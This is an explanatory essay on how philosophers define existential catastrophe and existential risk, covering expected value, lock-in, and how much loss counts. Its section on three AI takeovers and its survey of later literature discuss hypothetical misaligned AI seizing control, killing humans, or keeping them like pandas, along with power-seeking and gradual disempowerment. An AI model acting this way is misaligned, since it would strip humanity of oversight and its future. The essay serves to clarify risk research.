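# Existential catastrophe: what the term means and what counts as one

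## What is an existential catastrophe, and how does it differ from existential risk?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Both definitions come from *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020). Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation so complete that nobody ever rebuilds it, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. He describes losing our potential as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". In this literature, lock-in means entering a state of the world that is extremely unlikely ever to end.

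A new dark age, however terrible, would not be an existential catastrophe if people could recover from it. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry in the wiki of the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), sets the same threshold for a collapse of civilisation, which must be both global and irreversible. A worldwide collapse that people later reverse is only a "global catastrophe".

Ord's definitions of the two terms came late in the discussion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom started in *Existential Risks* (2002) by defining only existential risk. The catastrophe itself got a settled name and its own definition afterwards.

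### Potential, humanity and expected value

"Potential" means what humanity could still achieve. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis collects Ord's remarks on what he means by "humanity". He also counts the value of other animals, the environment and any creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. The definition refers to humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so if they fail, nobody is left to push the world towards what is best. If humans ever give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" includes those agents too.

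Bostrom also uses "humanity" broadly, to mean intelligent life that began on Earth. He thinks it "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" if our descendants changed so much, through evolution or by altering themselves, that they could no longer interbreed with people like us.

If humans died out and another lineage on Earth later evolved intelligence, the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" would literally cover that lineage too, although Bostrom has written elsewhere that its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants". Under that wording, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, or not bad at all, if some unrelated species were going to make good use of our part of the universe. Convergence Analysis accepts this drawback, partly to stay in line with the established definitions.

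Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it to estimate that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This figure is the world's population multiplied by one in a thousand, and no one could identify which eight million people it refers to.

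Gowers's sum counts only people alive now, but anyone weighing an existential catastrophe has to count the whole future, and then expected value can fall without a matching loss of potential. In a made-up example, humanity has a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets a future worth nothing, so the expected value is 60. If some event cuts the 60% chance to 6%, the expected value drops to 6, but the best future is still possible, so in one sense humanity has kept its potential. Philosophers disagree about whether a definition should be based on expected value or potential.

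### Why the event and the risk need separate names

An existential catastrophe is a type of possible event, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) treats this distinction as relatively clear in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, but it gets blurred in use because people use "risk" in different senses. It can mean a probability, as when someone says that existential risk has risen since 1945, or a hazard, as when someone calls engineered viruses an existential risk. Gowers uses "x-risk", the common abbreviation, for extinction by AI. He warns readers that by "the probability of x-risk" he means the probability of extinction by AI, although the phrase literally means the probability of a probability.

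Professional risk analysts may use "risk" in yet another sense. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses the formula R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. This formula includes the size of the loss in the risk, whereas Ord's usage treats the loss as part of the event. Benthall notes that the maximum exposure would be every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out, so even a small H could give an enormous R.

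Bostrom's best example of the difference between an existential risk and an existential catastrophe is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, the first that humans ever made. He argues that a risk exists if people have some subjective probability of the bad outcome, given the knowledge and understanding available to them.

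Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense, but he asks for the "best current subjective estimate", which has to answer to the evidence, so worry alone is not quite enough to create an existential risk. He suggests betting odds as one way to picture such an estimate, though he notes that betting on human extinction would be foolish because the winner could never collect. He uses the subjective sense because people have to base their decisions on it. He applies the same reasoning to particle accelerators. Our best theories appear to rule out an experiment that destroys the planet, and cosmic rays already collide at far higher energies without doing so, but physicists run experiments because they do not know exactly what will happen.

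Philosophers call a judgement ex ante if it rests on the probabilities at the time, and ex post if it rests on how things turned out. Greaves points out that existential risk is an ex ante notion even if existential catastrophe is defined ex post.

An existential risk can therefore shrink while the hazard stays the same. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gives an example from climate science. When he wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change thought that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. The existential risk is lower because extreme warming now looks less probable, and this required no cut in emissions. Ord calls this kind of change evidential, as opposed to causal. He also describes it as discovering that the risk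 was always lower, whereas Bostrom would say of the bomb test that the risk existed and then went away. Bostrom's wording seems better for people who have to act, because they can't act on odds they haven't yet discovered.

Nuclear war is a less clear case than the bomb test, because it is uncertain both whether a war would happen and whether it would be an existential catastrophe. Ord recounts in his book that on 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard and refused his consent. Luck prevented a possible war, whereas physics had already ruled out the bomb test igniting the atmosphere. Bostrom says only that the consequences of such a war "might have been persistent enough" to qualify as an existential catastrophe, and that there is a risk as long as we can't be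 sure they wouldn't be. He excludes a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, because humanity's potential would survive it.

The chance of a nuclear war is different from the chance of a nuclear war that destroys humanity's whole future. President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at 1 in 1,000, in part because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to extinction, and no solid story of how such a war could end civilisation for good.

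### How the wording changed

In 2002, Bostrom began by sorting risks on a grid by scope (how many people a risk affects) and intensity (how badly it affects each person). Probability was a third dimension, which he left off the grid.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

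Bostrom's "terminal" category includes outcomes that don't kill anyone. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people, because both radically reduce the victims' potential to live as they aspire to. His "endurable" category includes severe harms, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

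Bostrom places existential risks in the bottom right-hand cell and defines them as risks whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He doesn't define the outcome separately. He usually calls it an "existential disaster", including in Maxipok, his rule of thumb for moral action. "Existential catastrophe" appears once, in section 9.3, where he argues for pre-emptive action against a state that is about to release a world-destroying technology. Elsewhere he also uses "existential risk" for the outcome itself. For example, he sorts "existential risks" into four classes and then describes each class as an outcome, such as intelligent life going extinct in a sudden disaster.

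The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, credits this paper with introducing the term "existential risk". It does not credit the paper with introducing "existential catastrophe", and a single appearance in a paper that mainly uses another phrase is weak evidence that the term originated there.

By 2008 Bostrom had changed the grid so that an existential risk was "transgenerational" in scope, meaning that it affects everyone alive and every generation that could come later. In 2002 he had included future people under "global", in a parenthesis about "our successors". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reproduces the later grid from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited.

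Under the best-known definition, from 2013, an existential risk threatens either to bring about the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or to destroy its potential for "desirable future development" in a way that is "permanent and drastic". "Premature" was added because humanity must end eventually, and Greaves observes that if it lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, its extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision. "Desirable" was added because a civilisation might go on developing forever in a direction that nobody should want, but the word also requires users of the definition to have some view of what is worth wanting. Researchers outside philosophy have also adopted the wording, which appears in *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*.

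Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses both terms. John Danaher quotes its definition of existential risk on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The definition again covers extinction and any hazard that threatens "to otherwise permanently and drastically destroy its potential for future desirable development", and the only change from the earlier version is that it drops the word "premature". The term "existential catastrophe" appears in a heading of the book's chapter on doom, "Existential catastrophe as the default outcome of an intelligence explosion?" An intelligence explosion is a runaway growth in the abilities of machines. Because the book's definition was of the risk, readers had to infer what the catastrophe was, and they did not all reach the same answer. When the philosopher Gregor Betz reconstructed the book's argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*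 (2017), he defined existential catastrophe as "the extinction of human civilization", which is narrower than anything in Bostrom's definition.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord credit Bostrom with the concept of existential risks but reverse the earlier order by defining the catastrophe before the risk. They argue that an existential risk is the chance of a terrible event, so identifying one requires first deciding what counts as the event, which is "harder than it first seems to pin down". They define the catastrophe by a large loss of expected value. Ord's 2020 definition is worded differently but also starts with the catastrophe. It treats extinction as one way of losing potential, rather than as a separate alternative, as Bostrom had.

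### One in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (October 2023) reports this correctly in its text, but its headline replaces existential catastrophe with extinction. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as well as premature extinction, so his probability of extinction is at most 1 in 6, and we can't work out from the total how much lower it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised people to say "extinction risk" whenever that is what they mean, on the grounds that everyone understands the term.

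The number is also rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the estimates are meant "to show the right order of magnitude" and that readers should not take them as precise or completely objective. His estimates for the four hazards he revisited in 2024 were 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These add up to about 13.5%, most of it from AI.

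The one-in-six figure dates from 2020. In the 2024 talk, Ord gave no new numbers and said of the old ones that "none of them have moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw plenty of changes but no clear direction.

Other estimates are hard to compare with Ord's. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he didn't specify a time frame. In the autumn of 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites this estimate as a sign that "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, has gone mainstream. Hubinger's estimate covers only human extinction, while Ord's similar figure for AI, 1 in 10, covers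 any way in which AI might destroy humanity's potential, including ways that leave people alive.

Adding a phrase to cover those other outcomes does little by itself to clarify which ones count. The AI researcher Samuel Marks has written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall asks which outcomes those are: "What are we even talking about here?"

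## Does humanity have to go extinct?

One way to answer Benthall's question is to drop the words about "similarly bad outcomes" and count only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with a definition of this kind, which counts any event that leaves us with no living descendants. They like it because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. Applying it doesn't require a theory of what makes a future good, so people who disagree about that could still agree on whether anyone was left alive.

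Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to broader definitions on related grounds. They complain that the dominant approach to the subject defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by extinction. It counts that value using utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, which most people don't share. (Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their present nature, and longtermists give the far future great weight in decisions made now.)

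The word "existential" also suggests the narrow reading. Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike using it for events that leave everyone alive. But she thinks this is only a reason to find another word for the broader idea, which would still need a definition. She adds that the broader idea might also concern the existence of something: a flourishing future.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject defining existential catastrophe as extinction because of a case they call Example A. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes agriculture fail for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord date it to the takeover, which had already done most of the damage and after which extinction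 was only a matter of time.

The date of the loss matters to anyone trying to prevent it, because stopping the eruption would only have kept people under the regime for more centuries. The example is simple because it assumes that escape is impossible. A tyranny with a small chance of escape raises a separate question, which is how much must be lost for something to count as an existential catastrophe.

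### Catastrophes with survivors

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes, only one of which requires all intelligent life from Earth to end suddenly. The other three are defined in terms of "posthumanity", roughly a later stage at which people have used technology to go far beyond present human abilities.

A "bang" is a relatively sudden extinction, either accidental or deliberate. An engineered virus might cause one. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. The survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild an industrial society because their ancestors had used up the easily extracted coal and oil. A world government with good enough surveillance might also halt technological progress forever. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs.

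In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines that someone copies a human mind onto a computer, and the copy makes itself superhumanly intelligent, stops anyone else from doing the same and remakes the world to suit itself. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value, perhaps because evolution favours colonists who use all their resources to send out more colonists.

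What counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on what "desirable" means. Bostrom notes that if a desirable future has to include most people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now could be an existential disaster, because most of them would be dead by then. He leaves open whether a desirable future has to include them.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the scheme to four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity" as the stage that a civilisation reaches or fails to reach. Ord's three types are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. They match Bostrom's classes only roughly because they depend on what is left after the catastrophe.

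| What happens | Bostrom's term in 2002 | Bostrom's term in 2013 | Ord's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies early | bang | human extinction | extinction |
| People survive but never develop further | crunch | permanent stagnation | collapse, or dystopia if a regime enforces the halt |
| An advanced civilisation arrives in a badly flawed form | shriek | flawed realisation | dystopia |
| An advanced civilisation arrives and later goes to ruin | whimper | subsequent ruination | any of the three |

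Example A is a dystopia on Ord's list. On Bostrom's list it could be a crunch or a shriek, depending on how far technology had advanced before the regime took over, though a population that starves when the harvests fail sounds more like a crunch. If hostile aliens slowly conquered a civilisation spread across many galaxies, Bostrom would call it a whimper, while on Ord's list it would presumably count as extinction.

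The hardest case to match is what Bostrom calls technological arrest, in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. A comfortable, free society could be stuck this way for as long as it lasted. Bostrom counts this as a crunch, but it doesn't fit easily under either of Ord's headings for survivors, because such a society hasn't collapsed and nobody in it is oppressed. Someone who sees no great loss in missing posthumanity may not call it a catastrophe at all.

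Bostrom's 2002 list includes a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In the bang, it is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The bang is the odder entry because Bostrom defines a bang as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and the superintelligence is itself intelligent and began on Earth.

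### When Homo sapiens dies out and nothing is lost

Greaves tries to build the best possible definition in terms of extinction. Her first attempt defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Like Bostrom's 2013 definition, this needs the word "premature", and it also puts too much weight on the species.

Suppose that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, so a definition that mentions only our species would count this as a catastrophe, although most people would be glad of it. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

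Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction would be worse than the extinction of some other species. The first is that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being. The second is that only humans are intelligent enough to have raised their own numbers and living standards through technology, or to have any realistic prospect of settling other planets. A successor could have both features, whether it evolved or we built it. She therefore replaces "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", where sentient means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain.

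The phrase "on Earth" is wrong too, because an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if our descendants were thriving on other planets. But for Greaves, an unrelated alien civilisation elsewhere would not make up for the loss of all life that came from Earth, because she is interested in how much value is lost, not in its share of the universe's total. She ends up with "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

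This is the best extinction-based definition Greaves can find, but she rejects it as too narrow because it excludes catastrophes that humanity survives. Some of her examples resemble Bostrom's. In one that doesn't, extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support at any one time, without bringing extinction any closer. This could happen without a tyrant or the collapse of civilisation. Greaves then defines existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, assuming that premature extinction is very bad.

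### Three AI takeovers

An AI takeover is a useful case for testing whether an existential catastrophe requires human extinction. Humans could die out while intelligent life continued, or they could survive in a future with almost no value.

Suppose first that AI systems kill everyone and that the machines left behind have no experiences and make nothing worth having, like the solar-system calculator. This should count as an existential catastrophe under every definition so far. It meets only the second half of Bostrom's definition, because the machines are intelligent life from Earth in a broad sense, so that life has lost its potential but has not ended. Greaves's extinction definition covers the case because it includes the word "sentient". It would not cover the case if the machines were sentient and led worthless lives.

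Suppose AI systems kill everyone and then flourish. Greaves accepts that a takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if those beings are intelligent and sentient. She allows that even a takeover by non-sentient AI might not be one, if the AI went on to create many beings with high welfare. Her own definition arguably fails in that case, because intelligent, sentient life would have died out before the AI created more. A footnote makes clear that she is mainly concerned with whether there is a long future containing many beings whose lives go well.

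Torres finds this kind of verdict unacceptable and calls it the Problem of Bad Extinction. In Torres's example, the first mind to be uploaded to a computer belongs to a religious extremist. The uploaded mind copies itself many times, and the copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, colonise the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life continues and, Torres argues, its potential is intact, so under Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred.

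The example is strongest for people who measure potential by growth and technology, and Torres says in a note that the example assumes this transhumanist standard. Anyone who thinks that a cosmos full of murderous fanatics is not "desirable future development" can keep Bostrom's definition and still call the outcome a catastrophe. But if the successors' lives were wonderful, that reply would fail, and Bostrom's defender would have to say that killing every living human was monstrous but not an existential catastrophe.

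The third case comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026). A superintelligent AI with the wrong goals disempowers humanity, so that humans lose any meaningful influence over their future. The AI creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as we have conserved giant pandas. MacAskill and Assadi count this as an existential catastrophe, and they conclude that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for one.

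| Outcome of the takeover | Human species goes extinct? | Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life goes extinct? | Long-term potential destroyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die and worthless, non-sentient machines remain | yes | yes | yes |
| Humans die and sentient successors flourish | yes | no | no |
| AI keeps humans like pandas in a nearly worthless future | no | no | yes |

In the last column, "humanity" can include successors, as it can for Ord and Bostrom. Torres tentatively proposes instead that an existential risk should be a catastrophe for "our current population or any future population that we care about". It must also be global, affect every later generation and be terminal. Becoming the wise new species then doesn't count, because we would be glad to become it, while the extremist's takeover does, because we care about the people it kills. These are the answers Torres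 wants, but they depend heavily on who "we" are, and the extremist would presumably classify the cases differently.

The choice of definition can change what people work on. MacAskill and Assadi consider someone who believes that the effects of everything short of extinction will eventually fade. That belief supports maximising the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. This is a narrower rule than Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

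The narrower rule would not support work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, which Ord ranked as the highest priority. MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if AI killed every human, a civilisation that humans had originated would still exist. Their argument counts whatever the machines do as a civilisation, which seems too broad if the machines only calculate. They don't endorse the narrower rule, because they think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction and that the effects of lock-in would persist.

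### How people use the term

Torres wrote in 2015 that "existential risk" more often referred to the death of our species than to Bostrom's broader category. For example, the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defined the term as a risk to "the existence of our entire species". Torres also found the broader category hard to pin down, because no facts could settle what our "potential" is. A transhumanist might think we would fulfil it by colonising space, and an anarcho-primitivist by going back to hunting and gathering.

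Writers who know the broad definition sometimes use a narrower one. The review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that existential risks include irrecoverable collapse and some "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk because extinction is its subject. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes further and proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction, arguing that the AI debate is mostly about extinction.

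Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" when we mean extinction seems better. It is just as clear, and it leaves the term "existential risk" available for cases like Example A and the pandas.

AI researchers probably don't have only extinction in mind either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as a work about disempowerment that ultimately leads to extinction. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't require extinction. One of its premises is that AI systems will permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. A separate premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, which he gave a probability of 95%, assuming the earlier premises held. The other 5% allows for a future that goes well even though humans don't control it.

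*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes how humanity could lose control without any takeover. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, those systems depend less on human participation, which weakens the incentives for them to serve human interests. The paper treats a permanent loss of human influence of this kind as an existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the EA Forum, notes that discussions usually focus on fairly discrete events that would look catastrophic, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Gradual disempowerment might never include such an event, and people could be getting richer throughout.

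In November 2025, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research left disempowerment out of their taxonomy of "loss of control" because of its "uncertain nature". They compared twelve scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy, and distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. They tie strict loss of control to human extinction in their summary, but give extinction only as an example in the main text.

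The panda case is hard to place on this scale because humanity survives, but nobody can contain the AI, so the loss of control isn't bounded. An economic measure might also not register the case at all if the economy were booming under the AI's management.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats an existential catastrophe as the occurrence of at least one of three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent human disempowerment. We generally can't find the probability of avoiding all three by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each one, because that would assume the endpoints are independent. They can also overlap, since extinction also ends humanity's influence.

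Sienicki and Sienicki count human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end the relevant prospects for humanity's future. They say that anyone who allows for successors would have to revise this classification. They also say that disempowerment qualifies only if the loss of influence is permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's potential, so more automation isn't enough. Judging whether a loss meets this standard means deciding which kinds of influence matter.

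Surveys often combine extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the talk they could match, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

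These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. AI researchers who were asked the same question in a 2023 survey, without that assumption, gave a median answer of 5%. None of these figures show how much of the probability is for extinction, because a respondent certain that AI would kill everyone and one certain that it would keep us alive as we keep pandas could both have chosen the highest band.

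When Kestin and Soares asked about priorities, they mentioned only "the risk of extinction from AI". Among the matched respondents, 93% agreed before the event that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

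## How much must be lost, and how is the loss measured?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord follow Example A with Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and leaves "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape". It is unclear whether this case meets Bostrom's 2013 definition, which requires a "permanent and drastic" destruction of potential. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something that we have the same reasons to prevent as Example A. Counting it as one is also a problem, because people might overthrow the regime two centuries later and recover, and the loss would then not have been permanent.

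Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as something that humanity either has or has lost. The takeover destroys most of it and leaves a little. They therefore count an event as an existential catastrophe if it wipes out "a large fraction of expected value". Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes, because expected value had already fallen.

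Suppose the future has an 80% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0, so its expected value is 80. Then a regime takes over. Life under it is worth 0, and there is a 1% chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The expected value is now 1, a loss of 98.75%. If escape later becomes impossible, the expected value falls to 0 and a second existential catastrophe has occurred.

The second verdict depends on assuming that life under the regime is worth exactly nothing. If it is worth 1, the expected value after the takeover is 1.99 (a 99% chance of 1 plus a 1% chance of 100), and closing the route reduces it to 1.

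| Event | Life under the regime worth 0 | Life under the regime worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 80 falls to 1 (98.75% lost) | 80 falls to 1.99 (97.5% lost) |
| The escape route closes | 1 falls to 0 (100% lost) | 1.99 falls to 1 (49.7% lost) |
| People escape | 1 rises to 100 | 1.99 rises to 100 |

Whether a loss of 49.7% counts depends on what "a large fraction" means. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and this loss falls short of both. *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, a blog post about the 2015 report, quotes the definition as the loss of "most" expected value, which would also narrowly exclude it. Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague, but he requires most of our potential to be gone, with very little left. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* would write "the vast majority" into his definition.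 A lasting loss of 5%, like the one discussed in *Beyond Existential Risk*, is too small by any of these standards.

The loss is measured as a fraction of whatever is left at the time. Closing the escape route in the first column therefore counts as a more complete catastrophe than the takeover, even though it removes only 1 of the original 80 and the takeover removes 79. That seems right for people living under the regime, who have nothing else to protect. But for someone choosing beforehand which event to prevent, the takeover is 79 times as bad.

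Expected value can also depend heavily on an unlikely future. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth a million and a 99% chance of one worth 100. The expected value is 10,099. An event that rules out the million and guarantees the 100 destroys 99% of that expected value, even though the future would almost certainly have been worth 100 anyway. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report online, one reader doubted that such an event was a catastrophe. Another replied that this was what Bostrom had in mind, since a small chance of colonising the galaxy might carry much of the future's expected value. The definition implies the second view, so anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt either the definition or expected value as the measure. Greaves says that people who prefer another way of valuing uncertain prospects can use it in her definitions instead.

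### When expected value rises

If people escape from the regime, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the chance of one an "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. A tyranny that later falls is a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. This explains how the takeover could be worth almost any sacrifice to prevent and yet turn out much less badly than people had expected.

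Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of our planet's future. They add the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable.

Greaves points out that the same actions often reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. If a future worth 100 and a future worth almost nothing are equally likely, the expected value is about 50. Reaching the good future would double that value and reaching the bad one would destroy nearly all of it, so anything that improves the odds both reduces the risk and increases the hope. If the good future is already 99% likely, reaching it would add hardly anything to the expected value, while failing to reach it would still be a catastrophe.

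The two can also differ because of what we naturally call an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and perhaps a eucatastrophe, but it would be odd to call never founding one a catastrophe, because that is not an event.

### Judging by how things turn out

Greaves also considers an ex post definition, which drops the word "expected". An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. Under this definition, the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe only if people never escape. Someone living under the regime could say it was 99% likely to be one, but could never be sure.

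A stranger consequence of the ex post definition is that helping someone cross the road could be an existential catastrophe. The small delay affects who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed might set up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help would then have brought about the loss, so it would meet the definition.

Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong. It is no reason to stop helping people across roads, because refusing to help is just as likely to lead to a disaster.

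One way to avoid the result is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, such as the deaths in the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami. But most of the harm in an existential catastrophe is spread over the future that follows, so this rule would exclude even human extinction. Another way is to count only effects that someone could reasonably have predicted. Greaves thinks that anyone who adopts this second rule might as well use expected value.

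### What "potential" could mean

Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. He mentions two possibilities in a note in *The Precipice*, which Carlsmith quotes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

On the first reading, our potential is the value of the best future still open to us. In Greaves's version of Example B, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime. The best remaining future is still worth 100, so on this reading humanity lost no potential in the takeover. Even extinction might not reduce our potential, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put everyone back together. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring back the probabilities this reading was meant to avoid, because whether a possibility is realistic depends on how probable it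 is.

Carlsmith has a related worry about the word "open". A tyrant could choose to create a wonderful future, so that future is open in one sense, just as jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith. His own loose definition therefore refers to the paths along which civilisation could "realistically develop".

Ord's second suggestion is to measure potential by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many feared scenarios are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow anything like the best policy. If human dictators took over, the best policy for humanity would include their resignation, and the future could then be about as good as if they had never taken power. Their takeover could therefore count as little loss of potential. The measure works better for an asteroid impact that kills everyone, since no later policy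 could undo it.

Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say "expected value". She admits that her argument isn't conclusive. People who keep the word "potential" can say that humanity might retain its potential but never use it well, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes from an existential catastrophe. That distinction would be hard to draw if potential meant expected value.

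Both measures allow for a catastrophe in which people lose nothing they already have. Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, though the child may not suffer at the time.

### Greaves's test

Greaves states the expected-value definition as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

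E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α(E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

- V is the value of each possible way the world could go.
- p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports, for a given person at a given time.
- E[V, p] is the expected value of the world under those probabilities.
- p_C is what p becomes when we suppose that C happens.
- X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what p becomes when we suppose that X happens.
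- α is the "large fraction", a number below 1.

The left-hand side is the expected value lost through C, and the right-hand side is a large fraction, α, of the loss extinction would cause. In the first version of the tyranny, with extinction worth 0, the takeover causes a loss of 79. If α is 90%, the threshold is 72, so the takeover passes the test.

Comparing the loss with extinction excludes value that has nothing to do with us. Suppose that happy aliens in another galaxy add 1,000 to the value of every possible future. The takeover would then reduce the total from 1,080 to 1,001, a fall of only 7%. But extinction would also leave the aliens' 1,000 intact, so the two differences in the inequality are still 79 and 80.

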